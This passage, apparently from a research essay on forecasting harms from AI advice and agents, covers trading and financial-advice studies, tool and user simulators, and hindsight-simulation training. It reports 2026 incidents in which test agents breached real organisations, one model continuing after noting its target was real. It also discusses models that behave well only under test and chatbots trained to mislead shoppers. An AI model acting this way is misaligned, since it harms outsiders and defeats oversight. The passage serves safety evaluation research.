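*LiveTradeBench* (2025) had agents trade live for 50 days and found that strong performance in one market didn't carry over to another. Simulated (paper) accounts also leave out the effect of an agent's orders on prices, as *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) acknowledges of its own 102-day paper-trading test. The live results so far suggest that models tend to lose money when they trade often, but they don't establish how well any model chooses investments.

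### Advice to households

Most people who ask a chatbot about money want to know how much to save and where to put it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write such questions in their own words, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life.

Each of 1,000 simulated people starts work at 22 with no savings. Every year, the program picks a question from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answers it, and a second model turns the answer into amounts. For example, the advice for a 26-year-old earning $68,810 before tax is to spend $44,378 and save $17,845. The program then draws pay rises, job losses and market returns at random, based on US data.

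This avoids the 400-year problem because the researchers set the odds of every market return and can simulate a thousand lifetimes. The drawbacks are that the simulated people follow the advice every year and that the model of the economy has to be right.

The advice was mostly sensible. Almost everyone who followed it had over $10,000 in savings by age 30 and owned stocks, mainly through diversified funds, and the proportion of their wealth in stocks fell after about age 45. But the advice relied on rules of thumb and round numbers. People who followed it spent too little in retirement and cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings not to. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

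The wording of the question also affected the advice. Simulated people whose questions were written by men were about 5% richer at 60 than those whose questions were written by women, because the model recommended more shares to them. When the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the same questions, the label itself accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended stock funds. A grader reading one answer would have seen nothing wrong with it. Researchers have also tried training models on simulated hindsight about purchases, but this study used simulation only to evaluate the advice.

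Two experiments tested whether real people follow financial advice from AI. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants in a pension experiment changed their choices substantially after a recommendation from a general-purpose AI. The changes mostly affected how much risk they took and did not robustly improve returns for a given level of risk. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested advice on customers of a large European savings bank (137 of them, according to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work). Customers followed the advice more closely when a human banker had the final say. They made real investment decisions, but about personal loans, so the experiment shows little about how a household's savings would change over the years.

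Choukhmane and colleagues didn't follow real accounts. Of the studies here, only Barton and colleagues' followed thousands of real accounts, and those belonged to people speculating on memecoins. For ordinary household advice, a developer can learn a lot about what chatbots recommend and something about whether people follow the recommendations, but very little about the results.

### When many people get the same advice

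The correlation that makes results hard to measure can also cause harm. Suppose share prices drop and a million people ask the same chatbot what to do. It gives each of them a reasonable case for selling some shares, and a careful grader would pass every transcript. If they all sell that afternoon, prices fall further, which leads more people to ask the chatbot for advice.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes how this could happen at wealth-management companies. Agents there read the news, form a view, check the risk and trade, following the same steps for every client's money. Automated risk controls add to the problem because they respond to the same price swings at the same time.

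Barton and colleagues saw something similar in their first group, where every agent ran on the same model. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within one hour. In 3,878 episodes over the 21 days, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small design choices can influence what many agents choose. In the second group, agents saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets, and they chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

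Using several companies' models would help only partly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measured how far models' decisions deviated from a simple response to an asset's fundamental value. Leading models tended to deviate in the same direction, and this tendency was stronger between more capable models. Averaging any number of them would still leave about half the variance of a single model's deviations.

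Some evidence points the other way. In the contests that ThinkAdvisor describes, models made very different decisions under identical instructions, with Qwen placing 1,418 trades and Grok 158. But even slight agreement can make a large group of investors move together. If the correlation between investors' decisions were 0.1, any two decisions would look almost unrelated. Yet by the variance formula above, the average of a million such decisions would swing about 300 times as much as if they were independent.

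Under Wang's cost formula, if a million people each sold $1,000 of a stock with $2 billion of daily trading, its price would fall by around 2% × √0.5, or 1.4%. This is a rough guess, because the formula describes ordinary orders and doesn't account for people who panic when the price falls.

Before release, a developer could ask a model the same question a few thousand times, with different client details, and count how often it recommends the same trade. The answers wouldn't show how many people would act on them within the same hour, or who would be on the other side of the trades. If enough people sold at once to push the price down, some of those who lost money would never have asked a chatbot anything.

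## Agent actions that affect outsiders

When an agent takes actions itself, it may harm someone who never spoke to it. The developer may not learn of that harm by asking the user, as it could if the model had given the user bad medical or financial advice. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to book a plumber for one of her flats on Tuesday, and the agent frees a slot by cancelling another tenant's appointment. The landlord sees a confirmed booking and thanks the agent. The other tenant spends a cold week waiting for someone to fix his heating, and doesn't know that an AI was involved.

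The landlord's feedback would mislead the developer. The transcript probably includes the cancellation, as one line in the booking system's reply, but nothing about how it affected the tenant that week. The tenant isn't a user of the agent, so even a survey of every user would miss him, and if he complains, it will be to the plumber.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all learned that their agents had got into computer systems at real organisations during tests or other internal runs. Those organisations had not asked the agents for anything. Official accounts and released documents give dates for most of the steps, so these incidents provide rare evidence of how long a developer takes to hear about harm to outsiders.

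### Who noticed, and when

| Incident | Who it affected | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI, when it reviewed old runs | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face and, to a lesser extent, users of other services | Hugging Face | 20 July, 9 days after it began | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
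| Anthropic models, from April | Three organisations | Anthropic, when it reviewed old runs | 24 July, about three months after the earliest | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, May | Three companies | Apparently Irregular, the firm that ran the test | Late July at the latest, about two months later | 18 September |

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a cybersecurity test got into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In the Medicare incident, an agent with the more ordinary task of researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance programme and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates of that incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government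 released on 23 November.

The other two rows concern tests by Irregular, an Israeli security firm that evaluates models for AI companies. Anthropic gives its own account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Google confirmed its case in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

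Of all the organisations in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have caught the intrusion itself. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would ask why government systems had missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So a developer learns very little from a lack of complaints from outsiders.

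A single detection seems to have led to most of the others. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the two companies compared notes and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI went public on 21 July. That announcement led Anthropic to begin rereading its old tests two days later, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected AI companies in late July. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's message having prompted this, but nobody has said that it did.

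Outsiders sometimes detect a problem without the developer learning of it from them. In one of Anthropic's tests, harmful software that the model had published online ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about. The hosting site's security software removed the files after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the harm from its own transcripts.

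People can disagree about how bad a known breach was. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low, while Albanese called it unacceptable. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agency still had to take the portal offline, and its analysts worked overnight, but neither effect could appear in the agent's transcript. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google thought its case didn't warrant public disclosure because the companies had suffered no harm. Google had told those companies, and it may well be right, but this leaves the developer to judge how badly others were harmed.

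The table is only a sample. Meta has disclosed a similar case, ETV Bharat mentions a fourth incident at Anthropic, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering making such reports mandatory.

### Whether the transcripts were enough

Three of the four rows come from tests that the developers believed were isolated from the internet. Because these were tests, the developers or their testing partners had records of the breaches from the start, but anyone who read them would have assumed the targets were simulated.

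Some of those records would have worried a careful reader. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review. In four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. OpenAI later gave some of the Hugging Face runs to the automated reviewer that checks risky tool calls in Codex, its coding agent. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions.

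The transcripts did not show that the internet connection was live. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false. A grader who trusted the prompt would have seen a model attacking a fictional company, as the exercise intended. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. A grader who also believed the prompt could easily have accepted that reasoning. A log of network traffic would have shown that the connection was live, but nobody had checked one closely enough.

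The breaches were also rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found 6 that had reached outsiders, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Developers therefore have to search everything by machine, which is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of old data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, relied on often unreliable AI agents for most of the reading, and found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

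Someone also has to act on what the readers find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and fixed the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. More careful reading would not have helped much, because staff had seen the evidence but underestimated it.

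Response speed also matters. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action, and expects them to pause the run if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. This is much faster than the weeks and months in the table, but the harmful software in Anthropic's test ran on all 15 systems in the hour or so it was online.

A developer usually needs the outsider's records as well as its own to learn how far an action reached. Services Australia went through its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI's email described. METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, reconstruct the environments and interview staff, according to The Decoder. Better reading and a check of the network logs would probably have revealed most of these breaches within days, but would not have shown the developers what harm the breaches caused.

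These incidents are also weak evidence of how often agents harm outsiders in ordinary use. In the cybersecurity tests, the developers had switched off the safeguards that customers get, because they wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In early experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models attacked out-of-scope systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its public coding product. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found.

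### What a tool simulator is given

A tool simulator removes the danger to outsiders because no real service carries out the agent's commands. Tools are hard to simulate, though, since a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and many of the replies depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues, who made their chat forecasts by replaying old conversations, tried to solve this for coding sessions. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, which had handled the original sessions, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' replies.

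They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- **The original session.** If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as the old model did, the simulator can return the same reply, and for a similar call it can adapt the old one. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly down. This matters because models often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator has a sealed copy of the project, including files that the employee had not yet committed. If a command needs no network or other outside service, the simulator can run it and report the true result.
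- **Old replies from other sessions.** The simulator can search a database of past tool calls to see what a particular tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a call to a service would probably have returned, without changing anything there.

To test how convincing the simulated endings were, the team showed a judge, also built on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a judge that can't tell the difference. Each kind of help seemed to raise this rate on its own, and they worked better together.

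This is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator are the same model, so they may share blind spots. The team also spent eight rounds alternately tuning the simulator's instructions to make it more convincing and the judge's to make it harder to fool. The tuned judge is tougher than an untuned one, but a programmer who knew the project might still spot mistakes it missed.

The team's other check is more useful for forecasting. When GPT-5.4 reran its own old sessions with simulated tools, graders flagged each kind of misbehaviour about as often as in the real sessions. So simulated tools seem to lead to roughly the same behaviour as real ones, at least in coding work by OpenAI's staff.

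### Plausible replies and right consequences

Neither check covers what happens to other people. When the landlord's agent cancels the appointment, the real booking system only confirms the cancellation. If a simulator returned the same text, no judge could tell the two apart, but neither reply would contain anything about the tenant without heating. The judge's score would be the same whether the tenant had moved out the week before or had a newborn baby in the flat.

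A simulated reply can also be plausible and wrong. The Medicare portal let the agent in because of a flaw that Services Australia didn't know about. If OpenAI had run the same research task with simulated tools, refusing the agent's unusual request would have been more convincing than returning files, because most government sites would refuse it, so the test would have shown a failed attempt. Simulating the real outcome would have required information about the flaw.

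A simulator that always lets the agent in would have the opposite problem. The developer would see what the agent does with access, but not how often real sites would let it in.

A grader could still flag the attempt in either version. Tool simulators can therefore help a developer find out whether and how often an agent tries to do things it shouldn't, which is a large part of what the developer needs to know before release. They are much less useful for estimating how many of those attempts would succeed or how much damage would follow. They are also weakest when a new model acts differently from the old one, because the original session then gives the simulator little to copy. New kinds of harm are likely to arise in those cases.

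### Safe tests and real stakes

Williams and colleagues note that developers often can't recreate the outside world as it was. But if developers let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the leak or damage they want to forecast.

The problem is partly statistical. Suppose an agent harms an outsider in a share p of its runs. The probability that a live test of n runs includes at least one such harm is

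1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A live test reveals a harm only if the agent causes it during the test. For a 95% chance of this, the developer needs about 3/p runs, where p is the chance of harm in each run. If the agent harms someone once in 10,000 runs, the developer needs about 30,000 runs, which will cause three harms on average. The average is three whatever p is, because a rarer harm needs a proportionally longer test.

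A developer could reduce the damage by stopping at the first harm it hears about, but in the incidents above, the news took between nine days and about three months to reach the developer.

Before release, a developer doesn't know whether a model is safe, so a responsible test must prevent it from doing serious damage. After release, the model is useful only if some of its actions have real effects. Tests and real use therefore always differ in at least one way, however good the simulation. A capable model that behaved well only under test could look for that difference. It could misbehave only when it recognised that no tester would have allowed the harm, so it wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly.

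Current models may not be able to tell tests from real use reliably, since GPT-5.2 could hardly tell Williams and colleagues' simulated chats from real ones. The difference between safe and dangerous is also a matter of degree, so a developer could try to make tests steadily more realistic until a model can no longer tell. To confirm that this had worked, the developer would need to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, which is impossible before release. Results from older models are some guide, though a weaker one if the new model is much more capable.

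In the incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. Better simulations could make this worse, because a model that has seen thousands of realistic but fake companies in training and tests has some reason to assume that the next one is fake too. As a simple remedy, Anthropic suggests telling the model exactly which systems it may touch. This would probably have prevented some of the breaches, because the model would not have had to work out what was real.

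One way developers can ease the dilemma is read-only access, as in OpenAI's coding sessions, where the simulator could consult real services but not change them. This makes replies more accurate at little risk when the information is public or belongs to the developer. It doesn't show what happens when an agent changes something, such as the plumber's schedule. Reading can also cause harm, as in the Medicare portal, where the agent mostly read files it had no right to see. A request can also disclose confidential information that it contains.

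Another option is to test agents with people and companies that have agreed to take part. A plumbing firm could let an agent use its real booking system for a month, and its staff could report every mistake. The developer would get real reactions and hear about problems within hours. Firms that volunteer may watch the agent more closely than others would, which could make the results look too good. The bigger weakness is that these tests can still affect people who haven't agreed to them. The plumbing firm can't consent on behalf of its customers, and the security company that ran the harmful software in Anthropic's test was not a participant in that test.

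Developers can also limit the damage any one action can do. If a shop's refund agent can't pay out more than $20 at a time, the three expected mistakes in the calculation above cost at most $60, a small price for finding a fault that could cost far more after release. The same approach works for messages if the agent can contact only a few people a day, and for bookings that someone can restore. It works badly for private information, because nobody can take back a file once a stranger has read it.

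Low limits also raise the problem of behaviour again, because an agent that is careful with $20 may not be careful with $20,000. The developer can raise the limit in small steps and check the results each time, so that each step is a modest extrapolation from the last. This should catch ordinary carelessness that grows with the sums. It would not catch a model that behaved well until the sum was large enough to be worth taking, because that model would pass every earlier step.

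## Using models to simulate people and consequences

When the plumber's booking system confirms the cancellation, a developer could have a language model simulate what happens next. The model could play the tenant who lost his appointment, decide whether he complains or buys a fan heater, and describe his week. A grader could then judge that simulated outcome along with the transcript. This requires predicting both what people do after a model acts or gives advice and what happens to them as a result. There is much better evidence on the first kind of prediction.

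### Simulated customers and real ones

When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, medical chatbots looked more useful than they were, and something similar happens in customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated customers on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent works for an airline or an online shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the agent a database and the company's policies. Normally a language model plays the customer. A program then scores the run 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 if it doesn't.

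Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US adults to play the customers in 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. The team also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference came from the customer. After each conversation, the customer filled in a survey about whether the task had succeeded and how good the service was.

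To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, the team averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style of writing, how much information customers give at once, how they express doubt or ask questions, and how they react to trouble. Another compares the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the last compares the survey answers. Each behavioural feature gets the score

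100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For example, people used a polite word such as "please" in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48.

The human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so that is the practical ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

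When asked for a name and postcode, one real customer typed only those, and took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. About 29% of the human messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When an agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation, the human customer bluntly said so twice, while GPT-4o apologised and offered to start with a different one.

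Simulated customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect about 22 failures in every 100 tasks, but the agent would fail about 36 with real people.

The ratings were also too favourable. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1, which they consider typical, rate the same conversations that real people had rated. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and it also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had been completed, so a developer can't correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

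The benchmark's automatic score agreed poorly with both. Customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that scored 1. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.168 between the score and customers' judgements.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what users care about. That is probably true, since it can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, and later audits found faulty tasks in this version of the benchmark. But customers see only the agent's message that the refund is on its way, not the database, so some of the 70.6% may have believed a false confirmation. The study doesn't show how many. The air purifier was fictional, so customers also couldn't check whether the refund arrived.

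Better instructions didn't fix the simulators. On 50 of the tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt, and a different prompt may work better.

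The participants were also playing roles, as in Bean and colleagues' study, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues still recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, as long as people then repeat a smaller set of tasks and the researchers report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A simulator that imitates individual customers poorly can still predict how a large group responds on average. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, using 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In these experiments, researchers showed different texts or questions to randomly chosen groups and compared the answers. The team had GPT-4 respond to each version as a representative sample of Americans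 would, and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect.

GPT-4's predictions of experimental results matched the real effects about as well as people's pooled forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so memorized results can't fully explain it.

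However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which correlation does not measure. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. A developer could use such predictions to choose the best of three warning messages, but not to estimate how many people will heed it. The correlations were also lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, though they were comparable with those of expert forecasters.

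Effects that depend on a combination of circumstances seem harder to predict. According to *The AI interviewer*, which reviews some of this literature, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Many harms are interactions. For example, amoxicillin is dangerous to a man with a toothache only if he is allergic to penicillin and takes the pills. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 predicted the results of published field experiments correctly about 78% of the time, but less often for studies on gender or outside the West.

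Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on a harder task, predicting the size of each effect. She collected economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, with plans published in advance and results that first appeared in 2026. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into precise questions, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shopper buys something. Other models then forecast the answers without internet access. After screening out poor matches between questions and results, she had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended.

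GPT-6 Astra was tested on 862 of these questions, from 21 papers. Half its forecasts fell within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of that error comes from chance variation in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the error was 0.0145 for Astra and 0.038 for always predicting no effect.

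Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result in 75% to 83% of cases. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the ranges were a useful measure of uncertainty.

For safety, though, an error of 0.053 standard deviations can be large. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the Penda trial, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14, so the error would be about 7 patients per 1,000. That is more than the trial's adjusted estimate of the tool's benefit, which was 5 per 1,000. For a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, the same error would be about 5 in 10,000, or five times the harm rate. Vivalt's sample doesn't focus on rare harms, and models might do better or worse on them, but typical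 accuracy on ordinary effects isn't enough to judge safety.

The choice of studies may also overstate how well the models forecast. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and nobody writes such plans for most uses of a chatbot. She also can't fully rule out that a result leaked into some model's training data.

### Foresight and hindsight

Simulating outcomes requires predicting what happens to people as well as what they do. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences for people and used them to train a model. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common approach in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

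In RLHF, people usually judge an answer before they know how it turned out. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot falsely claims that a cheap 4K set has it. She buys the set, expects to be happy with it, and so rates the conversation highly. Training on that rating teaches the chatbot to raise expectations.

Liang and colleagues express this as two ways of valuing the same conversation. The shopper's utility adds up what she gets from each later moment,

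U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is her action, r is how good that is for her, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later moments count less. Let EU(s) be the utility she can expect if the world is really in state s and she acts on what the chatbot told her. Then

- **foresight value** = the average of EU(s) over the states she believes in after the conversation;
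- **hindsight value** = the average of EU(s) over the states that a world model considers likely.

Suppose a television that meets her need is worth +1 and one that doesn't is worth −1. After the chatbot's claim, she is sure that the set is 8K, so the foresight value is +1. The world model samples a state in which the set is 4K, so the hindsight value is −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing her beliefs, but not the hindsight value, as long as the world model never sees the conversation.

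The training loop works as follows:

1. A program draws a type of product and three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the full table. The shopper sees the options, sometimes with prices, and has a requirement such as 8K resolution.
2. The shopper, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, questions the chatbot and then buys one of the options or nothing.
3. The same Llama model acts as the world model and reports the result. With "partial hindsight", the shopper learns whether the product she bought meets her requirement. With "oracle hindsight", she gets the full set of information.
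4. The simulated shopper compares two shops' chatbots, now knowing how each purchase turned out, and says which service was better.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to answer as the preferred one did.

The advice also covered restaurants and online courses, and the team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind. For the RLHF version, they left out the third step, so the simulated shopper judged the advice right after the conversation.

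They scored the purchases from the table. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $1,860 for an 8K set when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score about 0.77.

With simulated shoppers, RLHF raised satisfaction while real utility fell, to −0.71 for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. The same chatbot reached +0.18 when trained with partial hindsight. The team then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, one trained with RLHF and the other with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service right after choosing. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and could keep or return it, and everyone rated the service again.

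| | Ordinary feedback training | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Score from the product table | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A developer that collected only the first rating couldn't have told the two chatbots apart. The information that distinguished them came after the conversation ended, and in this case a simulation supplied enough of it during training to make a large difference to real people's choices.

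The participants chose among imaginary products, though, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so participants could ask only about the feature or the price. The models were small even for 2025. Within that narrow setting, the simulated shopper matched people's choices well. In a separate check on ten scenarios, it preferred the same shop as the majority of participants every time and made the same purchase decision in 95% of cases. Picking one of four options leaves much less room for error than holding open conversations, as in Zhou and colleagues' study.

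### Whether the model's own world model suffices

Liang and colleagues claim that their result holds even if the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own world model. If so, a developer could train a model, even a small one, on consequences it simulated itself, without any outside source of truth.

They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the chatbot's own model, about a tenth of the size. Real utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The smaller world model made more mistakes, but they didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot gained nothing by lying. This is convincing as a claim about incentives.

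But the outcomes in the experiment were easy to determine. The world model needs only the product table to report whether a television meets the requirement, and the chatbot had that table from the start. Hindsight gave the person judging the service a fact from the table, so the simulation didn't have to supply any information that the system lacked.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer made an error and the table lists a 4K set as 8K. The chatbot honestly recommends it. The world model uses the same table, so it predicts a satisfied customer, the evaluator approves, and training reinforces the recommendation, even though the real customer receives a 4K television. Similarly, if a medical chatbot wrongly believed that amoxicillin was unrelated to penicillin, its own world model would share the error and predict that the man with the toothache recovers, even if he is allergic to penicillin.

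Simulating outcomes with the chatbot's own world model makes this worse in one respect. The simulated outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, but the simulation shares the chatbot's false beliefs, so it tends to confirm the chatbot's honest mistakes. A world model from another developer, trained on other data, would at least sometimes predict a different outcome.

The theory behind the method doesn't cover cases where the AI is wrong about how the world works. In a footnote, Liang and colleagues assume that the human and the AI share the same world model and differ only in their beliefs about the current state. For example, the human may wrongly think that the television is 8K.

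The incentive to mislead remains for any consequence the simulation leaves out. In one failure the team reports, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The table listed one at $950 and another at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. Under partial hindsight, shoppers learn only about the product they bought, so a satisfied customer never finds out that she overpaid by $180. To remove an incentive this way, a developer must first think of the consequence and include it in the simulated result.

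### How far off a simulated harm rate can be

It's possible to say exactly how much a simulator's errors can distort an estimate of harm. Let P be the real distribution over what happens after a model's output, and Q the simulator's. For a yes-or-no harm A, such as a double charge, P(A) and Q(A) are the real and simulated rates. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between them on any event, so

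|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The error in the harm rate therefore cannot exceed the distance between the two distributions. That distance is hard to measure for a whole chain of events, but a developer might know how accurate the simulator is one step at a time.

Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the simulator's distribution over the next event is within ε of the real one. Imagine running reality and the simulation side by side, matched as closely as possible. At each step they diverge with probability at most ε. After H steps, the probability that they have diverged is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is never more than Hε. So

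|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ Hε.

An ε of 0.01 would be good by current standards. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99% in text environments with a small state and fixed rules. Accuracy isn't quite the same as distance, but it gives an idea of the scale. Over 20 steps, Hε is 0.2. If the simulator estimates a harm at 1 in 10,000, the guarantee allows a real rate anywhere from 0 to about 20%, so it is useless for harms this rare.

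To guarantee that an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is off by no more than half its value, a developer would need Hε to be at most 0.00005. Over 20 steps, ε could then be at most 1 in 400,000. By the 3/p rule for agent tests, the developer would have to compare the simulator with more than a million real steps to have a good chance of seeing at least one error of that frequency.

A single omission can bring the error close to this worst-case bound. Suppose the real payment provider responds late 1% of the time and the simulated one never does. The simulator is then wrong by exactly 0.01 at each charge and exact otherwise. If every late response causes a double charge, the chance of at least one double charge in 20 charges is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, compared with zero in the simulation.

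In other cases, the error will be far smaller than Hε, because most of a simulator's mistakes, such as wording a support desk's emails differently, don't affect the harm. OpenAI's forecasts of chat misbehaviour were much closer to the measured rates than any bound of this kind would have guaranteed, and they deserve some trust because OpenAI compared them with real traffic. A simulator of consequences would need a similar record of comparison with real consequences.

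Liang and colleagues prove a different bound, on the error from stopping a simulation early. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, cutting it off after N steps changes the measured difference between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

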